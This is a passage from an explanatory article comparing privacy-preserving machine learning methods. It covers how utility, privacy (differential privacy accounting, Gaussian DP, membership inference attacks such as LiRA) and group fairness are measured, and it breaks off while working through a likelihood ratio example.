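# Comparing privacy-preserving machine learning methods: the missing standard for utility, privacy and fairness

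## The methods, the three measures and the missing standard

Privacy-preserving machine learning is the study of how to train and use statistical models on personal data while limiting what others can learn about the people in that data. Its techniques, called privacy-enhancing methods, include adding random noise during training, encrypting the computation and collecting less data. Most have drawbacks. Noise makes a model less accurate, encryption makes it slower, and both noise and deletion can hurt some groups of people more than others. Anyone choosing between methods wants to know how well the protected model performs its task (utility), how much an outsider can still find out (privacy), and whether the model treats groups of people alike (group fairness).

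Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed more than a dozen families of techniques related to data minimization, the legal principle that organizations should limit personal data to what a stated purpose requires. They found no consensus on the best way to measure utility, privacy or fairness, or on how to weigh one against another. They also found no standard dataset, since many methods suit only the domain they were designed for.

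The lack of a standard matters in practice because data minimization is binding law in the European Union and California, and violations have led to large fines. To judge whether a hospital needed its patients' exact ages, a regulator has to know how much accuracy the model would lose with age ranges instead, and how much safer the patients would be. Without shared measures, two competent engineers can give the regulator opposite answers.

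### A hospital and its options

Staab and colleagues use a hospital as their running example. The hospital gathers data from patients through paper forms, online surveys and medical devices, and wants a model that predicts each patient's chance of developing a certain disease. It can't build one itself, so it sends the data to a cloud provider, which trains the model and later runs it on new patients. Data can leak at every hand-over (the framework has six attacker positions), and a method that protects one hand-over often leaves others open.

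Federated learning leaves the records where they are. Each patient's device, or each hospital in a group training a model together, computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change. A recipient can extract whole training examples from these changes, so engineers often combine federated learning with encryption or noise.

Encrypted computation sends records to the cloud provider in a form it cannot read. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) describes two tools for this. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result while hiding their inputs from one another. Both need a lot of computing resources, and training under homomorphic encryption still works only for simple models.

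Anonymization changes the table before the hospital shares it. Under k-anonymity, a classic anonymization rule, the hospital makes values less precise or deletes them until every combination of identifying attributes, such as age and ZIP code, appears in at least k records. Nobody can then match a record to a person with a probability above 1/k. But if all the records with the same combination contain the same diagnosis, the table still reveals that diagnosis, even to someone who can't tell which record belongs to which person.

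To use synthetic data, the hospital fits a generative model to its real records and shares artificial patient records drawn from that model instead of its real records. A generator with too much capacity can memorize real patients' records, especially when the hospital has few of them. The synthetic data has no formal privacy guarantee unless the hospital trains the generator with differential privacy.

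Among data-reduction methods, feature selection drops attributes that add little to the prediction (vertical reduction), and record selection keeps only some of the patients (horizontal reduction). Record selection better protects the patients it leaves out but may leave the others less protected, because the same amount of training repeats each remaining record more often, and repetition encourages memorization. Dataset distillation computes a small set of artificial records on which training imitates training on the full data. It also lacks a formal guarantee unless its designers build one in.

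In differentially private training, the hospital and the cloud provider see every record, but noise added during training limits what the finished model can reveal about any one patient. In a local variant, patients randomize their own data before sending it. This also protects them from the hospital, but typically makes the model much less accurate.

Encrypted training and differentially private training show how misleading a single ranking of these methods can be. Ideal encrypted training produces the same model as ordinary training, so it loses no accuracy, and it hides the records from the cloud provider, but it does nothing about leaks from the finished model. Differentially private training in its usual form protects only against someone who holds the finished model. A table that compared the two by test accuracy would rank encrypted training first without measuring the protection that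 differential privacy offers. Differentially private training also needs more data to reach a given accuracy, so a hospital that adopts it may collect records from more patients, which is what data minimization is meant to prevent.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a procedure, not of a dataset. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and run the same randomized procedure A on each. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

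Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon caps the factor by which one person's data can change the probability of any result. Delta is a small allowance for failure, preferably less than one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of both mean stronger protection.

The blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* uses a survey about illegal drug use to show what epsilon means for a person. Each respondent flips a coin in secret. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the result. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. The ratio is three, so e^ε = 3 and epsilon is about 1.1. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that someone used drugs will put it between 25% and 75% after hearing the answer. In general, the observer's odds can change by at most a factor of e^ε. At epsilon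 5, that factor is about 148, and a 10% suspicion can rise to 94%.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out in its now familiar form. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so as to reduce its error) and takes a small step. DP-SGD changes the routine as follows:

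1. Draw a random sample, in which each of the N records appears with probability L/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the sample.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a threshold C, scale it down to length C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and divide by L.
5. Move the parameters a small step against this noisy average.
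6. Repeat for T steps, then compute the total epsilon and delta for the whole run.

Clipping caps any one patient's influence on a step, and noise proportional to that cap can mask the influence that remains. The last item on the list, the accounting method, can change the reported epsilon even when the model stays the same. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a run with a 1% sampling rate, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps. The best general method then available for adding up the privacy loss gives an epsilon of about 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, gives 1.26. By the odds rule, and leaving delta aside, a 50% suspicion could rise to about 78% under the lower figure and above 99.9% under the higher one. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the same model's leakage. A reader who sees "epsilon 9" in one paper and "epsilon 1" in another therefore cannot tell which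 model leaks more without knowing how each team did its accounting.

### Membership inference

The other common way to measure the privacy of a trained model is to attack it. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. De Cristofaro explains that this can do harm by itself. If a hospital trained a classifier on health records, learning that a person's record was among them reveals something about that person's health. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) formalize the attack as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*.

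1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, and may query the model and draw more data from the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record was in the training set.

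The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's error on a record is below some threshold, because training lowers the error on the training records. Stronger attacks account for some records being easy for any model. The attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

Two numbers describe the result: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of actual members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Many papers have instead reported plain accuracy over an equal mix of members and non-members, and Carlini and colleagues show how misleading that can be. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and attacked it with the simple error-threshold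 method. The attack was right 60% of the time, but its accuracy came from recognizing non-members, which harms nobody. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, where the attacker should be most confident of finding members, the attack was right only 48% of the time. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified no members.

The opposite mistake, dismissing a serious attack because its accuracy is low, is worse. An attack might identify 0.1% of patients with certainty and guess blindly about the rest. Its accuracy would be 50.05%, the same as that of a useless attack that does slightly better than chance on every patient. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would ignore it, which is why the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate should be reported.

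The guarantee and the attack both describe how much a model leaks about its training data. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, restate DP as a limit on an attacker's two error rates. Under this limit, the true positive rate can never exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus delta. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.3% of members if epsilon is 1.1, or about 15% if epsilon is 5. An actual attack gives a lower bound on leakage because it tests only one attacker, so the true leakage lies between that result and the DP limit.

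Membership is only one thing an attacker might want to know, and there are many other ways to measure privacy. In *Technical Privacy Metrics*, Wagner and Eckhoff (2015) described a selection of over eighty metrics. They sorted the metrics into eight categories by what each one measures, including the attacker's uncertainty, the attacker's chance of success, the time an attack takes, and how hard it is to tell two people apart. They complained that researchers kept inventing new metrics instead of using existing ones, which often made studies impossible to compare.

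Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues argue in *Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* that privacy has well-defined and accepted metrics, with a consensus on DP at least for statistical databases, while fairness lacks such agreement. Both surveys can be right, because agreement on DP for published statistics does little to help a hospital compare a DP model with a k-anonymous table or an encrypted pipeline, neither of which has an epsilon.

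### Utility

Most papers report utility as accuracy on some prediction task. Accuracy depends heavily on how common the outcome is, so it can be higher for a model that has learned nothing than for one that detects most cases. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 test patients go on to develop the disease. A model that predicts "healthy" for everyone is right 90% of the time. A model that catches 80 of the 100 but raises 150 false alarms is right 83% of the time.

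The area under the ROC curve (AUC) ranks the two models in the opposite order. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The model that calls everyone healthy gets 0.5, the same as guessing, while the other gets about 0.82 even if it outputs only yes or no. Noise heavy enough to push a model towards always predicting the common outcome could therefore appear to do little harm in a paper that reports accuracy and severe harm in one that reports AUC.

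Some researchers report the loss in performance relative to an unprotected reference model, either in points or as a percentage. This is closer to what a hospital wants to know, which is how much performance it gives up for privacy, but a weak reference model makes the loss look smaller. Suppose one team's DP model reaches 88% accuracy where its unprotected version reached 94%, and another team's synthetic data yields 85% against a reference of 86%. The DP model is more accurate, but the synthetic data shows a loss of one point rather than six, possibly because the second team never trained a good reference model.

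People who use synthetic and anonymized tables may not have one prediction task in mind, so researchers often measure statistical fidelity, which is how closely the averages, histograms and correlations of the released table match those of the real one. Matching histograms doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If the hospital shuffled every column of its table independently, every histogram would match perfectly, but the table would be worthless for predicting disease because test results would no longer be matched with patients' diagnoses. Distilled datasets are optimized for training a model, and their records don't have to look like real patients. A distilled set could therefore score poorly on a fidelity benchmark even if it trains an excellent model.

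### Group fairness

Fairness in this literature nearly always means group fairness, where some rate is equal across groups of people. Comparisons of privacy methods repeatedly use five measures, all calculated from the numbers of right and wrong predictions in each group. True and false positives here refer to the model's predictions about people, not an attacker's guesses about the training set.

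- The accuracy gap is the difference between groups in the share of correct predictions. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists the matching ideal, equality of accuracy, among the standard fairness criteria.
- Demographic parity requires that the model give a positive decision to the same share of each group, whatever the true outcomes.
- Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group. Among people who would in fact repay a loan, each group should have the same chance of getting one.
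- Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and also the same false positive rate.
- Predictive parity requires that a positive prediction be right equally often in each group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting creditworthy people from one group and the same share of another group at random. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates.

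A loan example from Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, illustrates the first of these worries. Of 60 orange applicants, 40 would repay and 20 would default. The model approves 28 of the repayers and 8 of the defaulters. Of 40 blue applicants, 20 would repay and 20 would default. The model approves 8 of the repayers and 4 of the defaulters. (The article's text swaps the two false positive rates, as the counts show.) Now suppose a privacy method adds so much noise that decisions about blue applicants are unrelated to whether they would repay, so the model approves 7 of the 20 repayers and 7 of the 20 defaulters. Decisions about orange applicants stay the same.

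| Rate | Orange | Blue, original model | Gap (points) | Blue, noisier model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.7% | 60.0% | 6.7 | 50.0% | 16.7 |
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 30.0 | 35.0% | 25.0 |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 70.0% | 40.0% | 30.0 | 35.0% | 35.0 |
| False positive rate | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0 | 35.0% | 5.0 |
| Share of approvals that are right (predictive parity) | 77.8% | 66.7% | 11.1 | 50.0% | 27.8 |

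The noise narrowed the demographic parity gap from 30 points to 25 but widened the equal opportunity gap from 30 to 35, so the model became fairer by the first measure and less fair by the second. A paper that reported only demographic parity could truthfully state that its privacy method improved fairness, even though the method had made lending decisions for one group random.

A researcher who chooses equalized odds must still decide how to combine two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, into a single score. The noisier model does worse if the score is the larger gap (35 against 30) but better if it is the sum (40 against 50). Shaham and colleagues appear to use the sum, because in their example of job applicants the gaps are 21.4% for true positives and 16.7% for false positives, and the equalized odds figure is 38.1%.

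Nor can a careful designer simply satisfy every measure. Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), proved that when groups differ in how common the outcome is, an imperfect model with predictive parity must have unequal error rates. Write p for the share of a group with the positive outcome, PPV for the share of positive predictions that are right, and TPR and FPR for the two rates as before. Counting the people in each cell gives

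FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but differ in p, their false positive rates must differ, and the gap can be large. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups have outcome rates of 50% and 30%. Positive predictions are correct about equally often for both groups (73.1% and 68.5% of the time), but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Anyone designing a benchmark that includes fairness therefore has to decide which inequality to tolerate, which is partly a moral choice.

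### Weighing the three

Even if the field agreed on one number each for utility, privacy and fairness, it would still have to trade them off. Many papers plot utility against privacy and mark the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on one measure without losing on another. These plots help compare methods within a paper but not across papers, because the axes and datasets differ. For example, researchers tend to test fair-representation methods on census tables and faces, and distillation on large image and text collections. The US standards agency NIST finalized guidelines for evaluating DP claims in March 2025, but did not try to specify how much of one measure is worth giving up for another. "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," said Gary Howarth, a co-author, who added that users have to answer the question each time they apply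 DP to data.

Researchers disagree most about how to measure privacy, and they hold four main views. Some want a formal guarantee as the common measure because it covers every attacker, including unforeseen ones. Others would measure what real attacks learn, because a guarantee's bound on leakage can be far higher than the actual leakage and many methods have no guarantee. A third group prefers disclosure tests, which measure how much better an attacker can guess facts about a person from the released data than from a baseline without that person's record. A fourth group thinks no single measure is enough, and that every privacy score should come with a statement of who the attacker is, what they can see and what they want to learn.

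## The case for a formal guarantee as the common measure

Supporters of differential privacy start from the failures of earlier methods. Researchers found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in an "anonymized" dataset by matching it with public voter registration records, and identified Netflix subscribers by matching anonymized viewing histories with the Internet Movie Database. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, argues that the anonymization rules were inadequate even when followed correctly, because they ignored what an attacker might know from other sources.

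DP accounts for outside knowledge by comparing what an attacker could learn with and without a person's record in the data, given the same outside knowledge in both cases. In the Netflix example, the attacker has the film database either way. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains that if people could reach the Netflix data only through a DP procedure, the film database would help an attacker no more against a subscriber in the data than against someone outside it. A hospital that relies on DP therefore doesn't have to guess which other datasets will be online in ten years. The argument also assumes nothing about the attacker's method, and almost all the algorithms in the book hold against attackers with unlimited computing power.

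The guarantee covers only the effects of a person's participation in the data. Suppose a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of a smoker named Mary. In Dwork's view, the finding harmed Mary but her participation did not, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without her. This suits a comparison of methods, since learning a real medical pattern does not count against a model's privacy.

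Privacy losses under DP also add up in a known way. Dwork and Roth show why this matters with the example of someone who asks a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both questions concern large groups, but the difference between the answers reveals whether X has the trait. Under DP, two releases with epsilons of 1 and 2 have a combined epsilon of at most 3 (the deltas add up too), so a hospital that publishes a new model every year can keep a running total. Dwork calls the choice of epsilon a social question, partly because these losses build up over a lifetime and across many databases.

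The last argument is that a formal guarantee is a property of the procedure rather than of a test. An attack score depends on which attacks someone tried, so the method that scores safest this year can do badly against a better attack next year. A correct proof still holds when attacks improve, and nothing anyone later computes from the finished model can weaken the guarantee. If epsilons were comparable across methods, a benchmark could therefore report them and rank the methods by them.

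### Why published epsilons are hard to compare

A DP-SGD run has a different epsilon for every delta, and the researchers pick the delta. They typically choose a value between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, depending on the dataset, according to *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025). *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives figures in which the same level of protection has an epsilon of 4.4 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ and 5.8 at 10⁻⁸. Teams with more records tend to use smaller deltas, which makes their methods look worse than they are.

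The reported guarantee also depends on the accounting method, as the gap between 9.34 and 1.26 for Abadi and colleagues' example run showed. Newer accountants still give different results. For one run of 1,000 steps, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) gives an upper limit on delta, at epsilon 1, of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ using Rényi accounting, which grew out of the moments accountant. A method that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss gives about 9.9 × 10⁻⁹, over 3,000 times smaller. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) reports a new Rényi accountant that gives lower epsilons than so-called lossless accountants in most of the settings it covers, with larger gains for longer training.

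A mismatch between the proof and the code is more worrying, because a guarantee covers only the procedure it was proved for. The standard proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently at random. Many programmers instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size, which often works better in practice, and then report the epsilon for Poisson sampling. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common. In the 1,000-step run, shuffling gives a delta of at least 0.018 at epsilon 1, more than a million times the limit for Poisson sampling. Because 0.018 is a lower limit, loose accounting can't explain the gap, and the shuffled algorithm does offer a weaker guarantee. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe a similar problem in computer arithmetic, where rounding leaves gaps in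 the values that Laplace noise can take, and an attacker can exploit those gaps with a few queries.

Papers also define neighboring datasets differently. In some, neighbors differ by the addition or removal of one record, while in others they differ by the replacement of one record. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so an epsilon of 1 under the first definition may become 2 under the second.

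### Units of protection

The definition of DP refers to one person's data, but in practice the protected unit may be a training example, a stretch of text or everything a person contributed, and the choice affects what the guarantee covers. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Google's one-billion-parameter language model of the same name. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the team counted after sampling documents and packing them into sequences. A long document fills several sequences. The team could also sample the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units.

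A text that appears in seven sequences therefore has weaker protection than the headline guarantee. Applying the DP inequality seven times gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. By the odds rule, an observer's odds could then change by a factor of about 1.2 million, compared with about 7 for a single sequence. This simple calculation may overstate the loss, but probably not by enough to make the comparison valid. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (2024) uses a much more careful method and finds that, in typical image-training settings, epsilon grows almost in proportion to the number of records protected together.

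The VaultGemma team states its unit and warns about repeats. A reader who sees only "epsilon 2.0" in a table would miss both, and might conclude that the model is as private as a hospital classifier with an epsilon of 2 per patient, even though VaultGemma's guarantee covers several hundred words of text and the classifier's covers a person.

The weaker guarantee can still be useful. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without DP had memorized some text. But privacy came with a large loss of utility. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on a trivia benchmark, against 39.8 for a newer non-private Gemma of the same size.

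### Trade-off curves and Gaussian DP

A benchmark can set the unit of protection and could also fix delta, but *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single epsilon-delta pair would still discard most of what researchers know about a method. The full guarantee has two equivalent forms. A privacy profile gives a delta for every epsilon. A trade-off curve f gives, for every false positive rate α, the lowest false negative rate f(α) that any membership attacker can achieve. The best attacker's true positive rate is 1 − f(α), so a higher curve means better protection. Random guessing gives the line f(α) = 1 − α.

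Their main example is an image classifier that reaches 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. The full trade-off curve shows that an attacker with a 10% false positive rate can identify at most 61% of members. The epsilon-delta pair alone gives a limit of 99.95%. Its bound on true positives multiplies the false positive rate by e⁸, which is nearly 3,000, so at a 10% rate it sets no limit at all. The 99.95% comes from a mirror-image condition on the attacker's false negatives. Both figures assume Poisson sampling, but Modi and colleagues list the work that trained this classifier among those that apply Poisson accounting to shuffled batches. Even the 61% may therefore understate the risk for the model that the researchers actually trained.

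A whole curve is awkward to print in a table. Gomez and colleagues want to summarize it with Gaussian DP (GDP), which has one parameter, μ. Imagine that an attacker sees a single number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The bell curve centers on 0 if the target's record was absent from the training data and on μ if it was present. A procedure satisfies μ-GDP if membership inference against it is at least as hard as this guessing game. The trade-off curve of the game is

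f_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If μ = 1 and the false positive rate is 5%, the attacker guesses "member" only when the draw exceeds 1.645, because a draw centered on 0 does so 5% of the time. A draw centered on 1 exceeds 1.645 about 26% of the time, so the attacker identifies at most 26% of members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 1.8%. For repeated releases, the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values, so four releases with μ = 0.5 each have a combined μ of 1.

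With μ, Gomez and colleagues can compare guarantees that use different deltas. A Gaussian mechanism (a procedure that adds Gaussian noise to a result) with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ has a μ of 1.26. One with an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ has a μ of 1.31. The first mechanism is therefore more private at every false positive rate, despite its higher epsilon. The difference is small. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate is limited to about 14% for the first mechanism and 15% for the second. But a table sorted by epsilon would put them in the wrong order.

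The summary is only useful if the real curve is close to a Gaussian one, and Gomez and colleagues measure this with a quantity called regret. They choose the smallest μ whose curve never overstates the protection. They then shift the exact curve left and down by equal amounts until no part of it lies above the reported curve:

regret = the smallest κ ≥ 0 such that f(α + κ) − κ ≤ f_μ(α) for every α.

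A regret below 0.01 means the summary overstates the attacker's greatest advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, by at most two percentage points. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the regret is about 0.001 with GDP and 0.217 with the single epsilon-delta pair. (The paper's text gives μ = 1.57 for this classifier and a table gives 1.3, but only 1.57 matches the 61% limit.) An error of 0.01 could matter a great deal at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so Gomez and colleagues also compared the curves on a logarithmic scale. They found that the curves matched closely whenever the regret was below 0.01.

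As a rule of thumb, they expect a good fit for any DP-SGD run with a noise multiplier σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps but with a noise multiplier of only 0.61, so somebody would have to compute its regret before trusting a μ for it. This takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

GDP fits some procedures badly. For the coin-flip survey about drug use, DP limits the true positive rate to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The smallest valid μ for that survey is about 1.35, which would allow a true positive rate of 4.1%. This μ doesn't understate the risk, but at that false positive rate it overstates it almost fourteenfold. If only one epsilon-delta pair is known for a procedure, and delta is above zero, no finite μ is guaranteed. Gomez and colleagues recommend that researchers in such cases report the tightest guarantee they have, alongside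 the usual epsilon.

Existing guidelines use epsilon, so a regulator would also need a way to convert epsilon to μ. Kulynych and Honkela match the two by the success of the best attack and find that the conversion depends on the attack's false positive rate. An epsilon of 1 corresponds to a μ of 0.40 at a false positive rate of 1%, but 0.23 at 0.001%. They suggest dividing epsilon by five as a cautious general rule, or by three where rare events don't matter.

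### Operationally equivalent epsilon

*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, November 2026) challenges both ways of reporting with an example. Two mechanisms answer the same question, whose true answer can change by at most 1 when one person's record changes. One adds Laplace noise, the standard choice for DP with a delta of zero, and the other adds Gaussian noise. Both kinds of noise have a variance of 2, so the answers are equally accurate on average.

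The trade-off curves of the Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms cross, so neither is more private throughout, and the form of the guarantee determines which one seems more private. In epsilon-delta form, Laplace seems far more private, with an epsilon of 1 at a delta of zero, compared with 4.49 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ for Gaussian. In Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) form, Gaussian seems more private because it needs a μ of only 0.71, compared with 1.03 for Laplace.

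Terada and colleagues propose to fix a false positive rate α, find the highest true positive rate g that the guarantee allows there, and report the epsilon that would give the same limit under pure DP (DP with a delta of zero). They call this the operationally equivalent epsilon:

ε_α = the larger of ln(g/α) and ln((1 − α)/(1 − g)).

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, Laplace | Highest true positive rate, Gaussian | Equivalent epsilon, Laplace | Equivalent epsilon, Gaussian |
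|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Laplace noise protects better against an attacker who makes few false accusations, and Gaussian noise against one who makes many. Confident identification does the most harm, so a hospital would probably care more about the top rows and prefer Laplace noise for this question. If it had compared the two by GDP alone, it would have chosen Gaussian noise.

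Terada and colleagues' main application is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau announced an epsilon of 19.61 for the data that states use to redraw electoral districts, and the figure led critics to doubt that the census protected anyone. Terada and colleagues reconstructed the figure from the bureau's documents and code. The bureau had tracked its privacy loss with another variant, zero-concentrated DP, and converted the results to epsilons at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. It got 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for housing units, and announced their sum in its press release. Combining the two losses before converting them gives 17.44, which is also the total in the bureau's budget document.

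Under either figure, an attacker could reach a true positive rate of practically 100% at a false positive rate of 1%. Under the original guarantee, that rate is at most 69.8%, which corresponds to an equivalent epsilon of 4.25. At false positive rates of 5% and 10%, the equivalent epsilons are 2.94 and 3.18. Terada and colleagues conclude that nobody should judge the census mainly by the epsilon of 19.61.

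They are right about the conversion, but the lower numbers are not very reassuring. A limit of 69.8% still allows a very successful attack, although only by someone who knows almost everything else in the database. When Terada and colleagues approximate the bureau's noise with ordinary Gaussian noise, the figure falls to 48.7%. The results also depend on the chosen false positive rates. Under the same approximation, a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is below the 1% to 10% range they summarize, gives a true positive rate of about 21% and an equivalent epsilon of about 5.4. The analysis also leaves out the figures the bureau published without noise, such as state population totals and the number of housing units in each block.

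An equivalent epsilon describes one point on a curve. It is not a DP guarantee, and it contains too little information to total the privacy losses from several releases, so Terada and colleagues want organizations to publish the original guarantee next to it. Their dispute with Gomez and colleagues is narrower than the opposite rankings suggest, because both groups start from the attacker's best possible performance at every false positive rate and differ only in how they summarize it. A benchmark that covered only DP-SGD could reasonably use μ, but one that mixed kinds of noise would do better to report the limits on the attacker's performance at a few agreed false positive rates, including a very low one.

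### What supporters concede

A strong privacy guarantee reduces accuracy, however well it is reported. Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10 for private training at an epsilon near 1, against more than 99% without privacy, and getting above 80% took an epsilon of about 8. Developers who need an accurate model therefore often accept a weak worst-case guarantee, and some value DP-SGD mainly as a practical defense against known attacks.

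The proven limit can also be far above what attackers achieve. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) compares the theoretical epsilon of DP-SGD with the epsilon that attacks of different strengths could demonstrate. An attacker with every power the proof allows, including control over the training dataset, came very close to the theoretical epsilon. An attacker who didn't tamper with the data, gradients or inputs demonstrated a much lower value. Later work narrowed the gap even for weaker attackers. According to Modi and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated leakage within about 30% of the proven epsilon under a wide range of assumptions, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. These tests usually plant an unusual or mislabeled record, so they show how much can leak about the most exposed person, not about a typical patient.

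Modi and colleagues then built an algorithm for which the two kinds of measurement give different results. Their version of DP-SGD periodically scores each training example, for instance by the size of its gradient, and stops using the examples with the highest scores. Each score depends only on the example itself and on the model, which is already private. Two datasets that differ in one record therefore still differ in at most one after filtering, so the proven epsilon stays the same and a ranking based on it would place the two versions equally. Yet across a broad set of existing tests with planted records, the demonstrated epsilon fell to nearly zero, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered version leaks less than ordinary DP-SGD or the tests fail to detect some of its leakage.

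Methods without DP get no score. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that a procedure with no randomness can't satisfy the definition except in trivial cases. If removing one patient changes the output of such a procedure, the probability of the original output falls from one to zero, which no finite epsilon allows. A hospital that replaces exact ages with ten-year ranges therefore gets the same result as one that publishes its raw records. Dwork and Roth would consider this partly fair, since attackers have broken so many anonymized datasets by linking them to others. But the comparison would not help a regulator decide whether the hospital needed exact ages in the first place.

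## The case for measuring what attacks can learn

A hospital that replaces exact ages with ten-year ranges has no epsilon to report, but it can still train a model on the coarser records and attack that model. Researchers can run the same membership inference attack on models trained with noise, on distilled data or with no protection, so attack scores cover methods that have no formal guarantee. They also measure actual leakage. If an attacker can identify 30% of the patients in a training set while wrongly flagging one in a thousand people outside it, the model is exposing those patients' membership, even if the training algorithm has a formal guarantee.

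De Cristofaro calls membership inference a measuring stick for leakage. If an attacker can tell that a known record was in a model's training data, the model carries information about that record, and the attacker can often mount other attacks. Regulators can also use a successful attack to support a suspicion that a company trained on personal data without a legal basis.

### The likelihood ratio attack

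Most recent studies use the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the paper that set out the membership game. The simple error-threshold attack applies the same threshold to every record, even though a model may have a low error on an ordinary picture it wasn't trained on and a high error on an unusual one it was trained on. LiRA tests each record separately, using shadow models trained to imitate the target on data from the same population.

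1. Train many shadow models on random datasets, so that half of them have seen the record and half have not.
2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Compute the mean and variance of these values separately for the models that saw the record (μ_in, σ²_in) and those that did not (μ_out, σ²_out).
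4. Query the target model on the record and convert its confidence in the same way, to get s.
5. Divide the height of the "in" bell curve at s by the height of the "out" curve at s.
6. Guess "member" if this ratio is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations and fewer members found.

Suppose shadow models trained on a patient's record typically give her correct diagnosis a confidence of 95%, while those trained without it typically give it 60%. In log-odds, these are 2.94 and 0.41. The target model is 93% confident, or 2.59 in log-odds. If the log-odds in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, that confidence is about ten times as likely when her record was in the training data as when it wasn't.

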